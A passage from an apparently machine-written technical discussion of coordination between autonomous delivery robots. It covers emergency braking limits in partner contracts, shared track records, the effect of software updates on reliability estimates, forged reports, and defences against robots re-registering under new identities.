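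Fallback behaviour must also stay within the limits that the partner machine assumes. A leader that normally brakes at no more than 8 m/s² might brake at 10 m/s² when its own monitor raises an alarm. The follower's guarantee would then fail when it is most needed. The leader's contract should therefore state its maximum emergency braking, and testers should trigger each machine's fallback separately and then both together. They should also check that the machines can return to normal operation, for example by having one robot at the ramp offer help again after a few refusals.

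### Shared track records

A machine could get information about an unfamiliar partner from others that have worked with it. The owners of a building might keep a shared record of how often each delivery robot completed its jobs, blocked a doorway or failed to help at a ramp. The sample A2A card has no field for this information, and Ghumare notes that the protocol also has no standard registry of agents.

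A robot's past conduct with others is probably most informative about properties it carries from one partner to the next, such as reliable motors or a willingness to help when helping puts it at a disadvantage. It is less informative about conventions, since a robot that has only met robots that keep left may still block the first one that keeps right. A record of this conduct is more useful if it names the partners as well as the results, because a newcomer can then look for partners similar to itself. Naming the partners would also reveal a robot that protects its record by avoiding difficult ones.

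Software updates make much of a robot's record obsolete. If a robot has completed 2,000 encounters without a failure, its failure rate with similar partners is probably below 0.15 percent. If it received new software 100 encounters ago, only those 100 are direct evidence about the current version, and the upper limit rises to about 3 percent. The earlier encounters are still some evidence of how careful the maker is, but even a careful maker can release a faulty update.

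Reports may also be false. Suppose a robot succeeded in 40 of 50 real encounters, and its owner adds 450 invented successes. Its recorded success rate rises from 80 to 98 percent. A competitor could lower the rate by inventing failures. Requiring both parties to sign the record of each encounter prevents an owner from inventing encounters with strangers, but two owners who cooperate can still sign any number of invented records. Reports from partners with no connection to the robot's owner therefore deserve more weight. Requiring two signatures also lets a badly behaved partner block a complaint by refusing to sign.

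A robot with a bad record may return under a new identity. At the ramp, it gains 2 points each time it refuses to help while its partner helps. If it is exposed after ten such refusals, it has gained 20 points and can then register again. One defence is a probation during which nobody helps newcomers. They earn 5 points per encounter instead of 8, so over seven encounters they lose 21 points, which is more than the robot gained by refusing. However, honest newcomers lose the same amount, and the probation must be longer if exposure takes longer. Requiring a deposit or a verified link to a company also makes a new identity harder to obtain. A company has less reason to register a robot again under a new name if it knows that its other robots will be penalised for one robot's misconduct.
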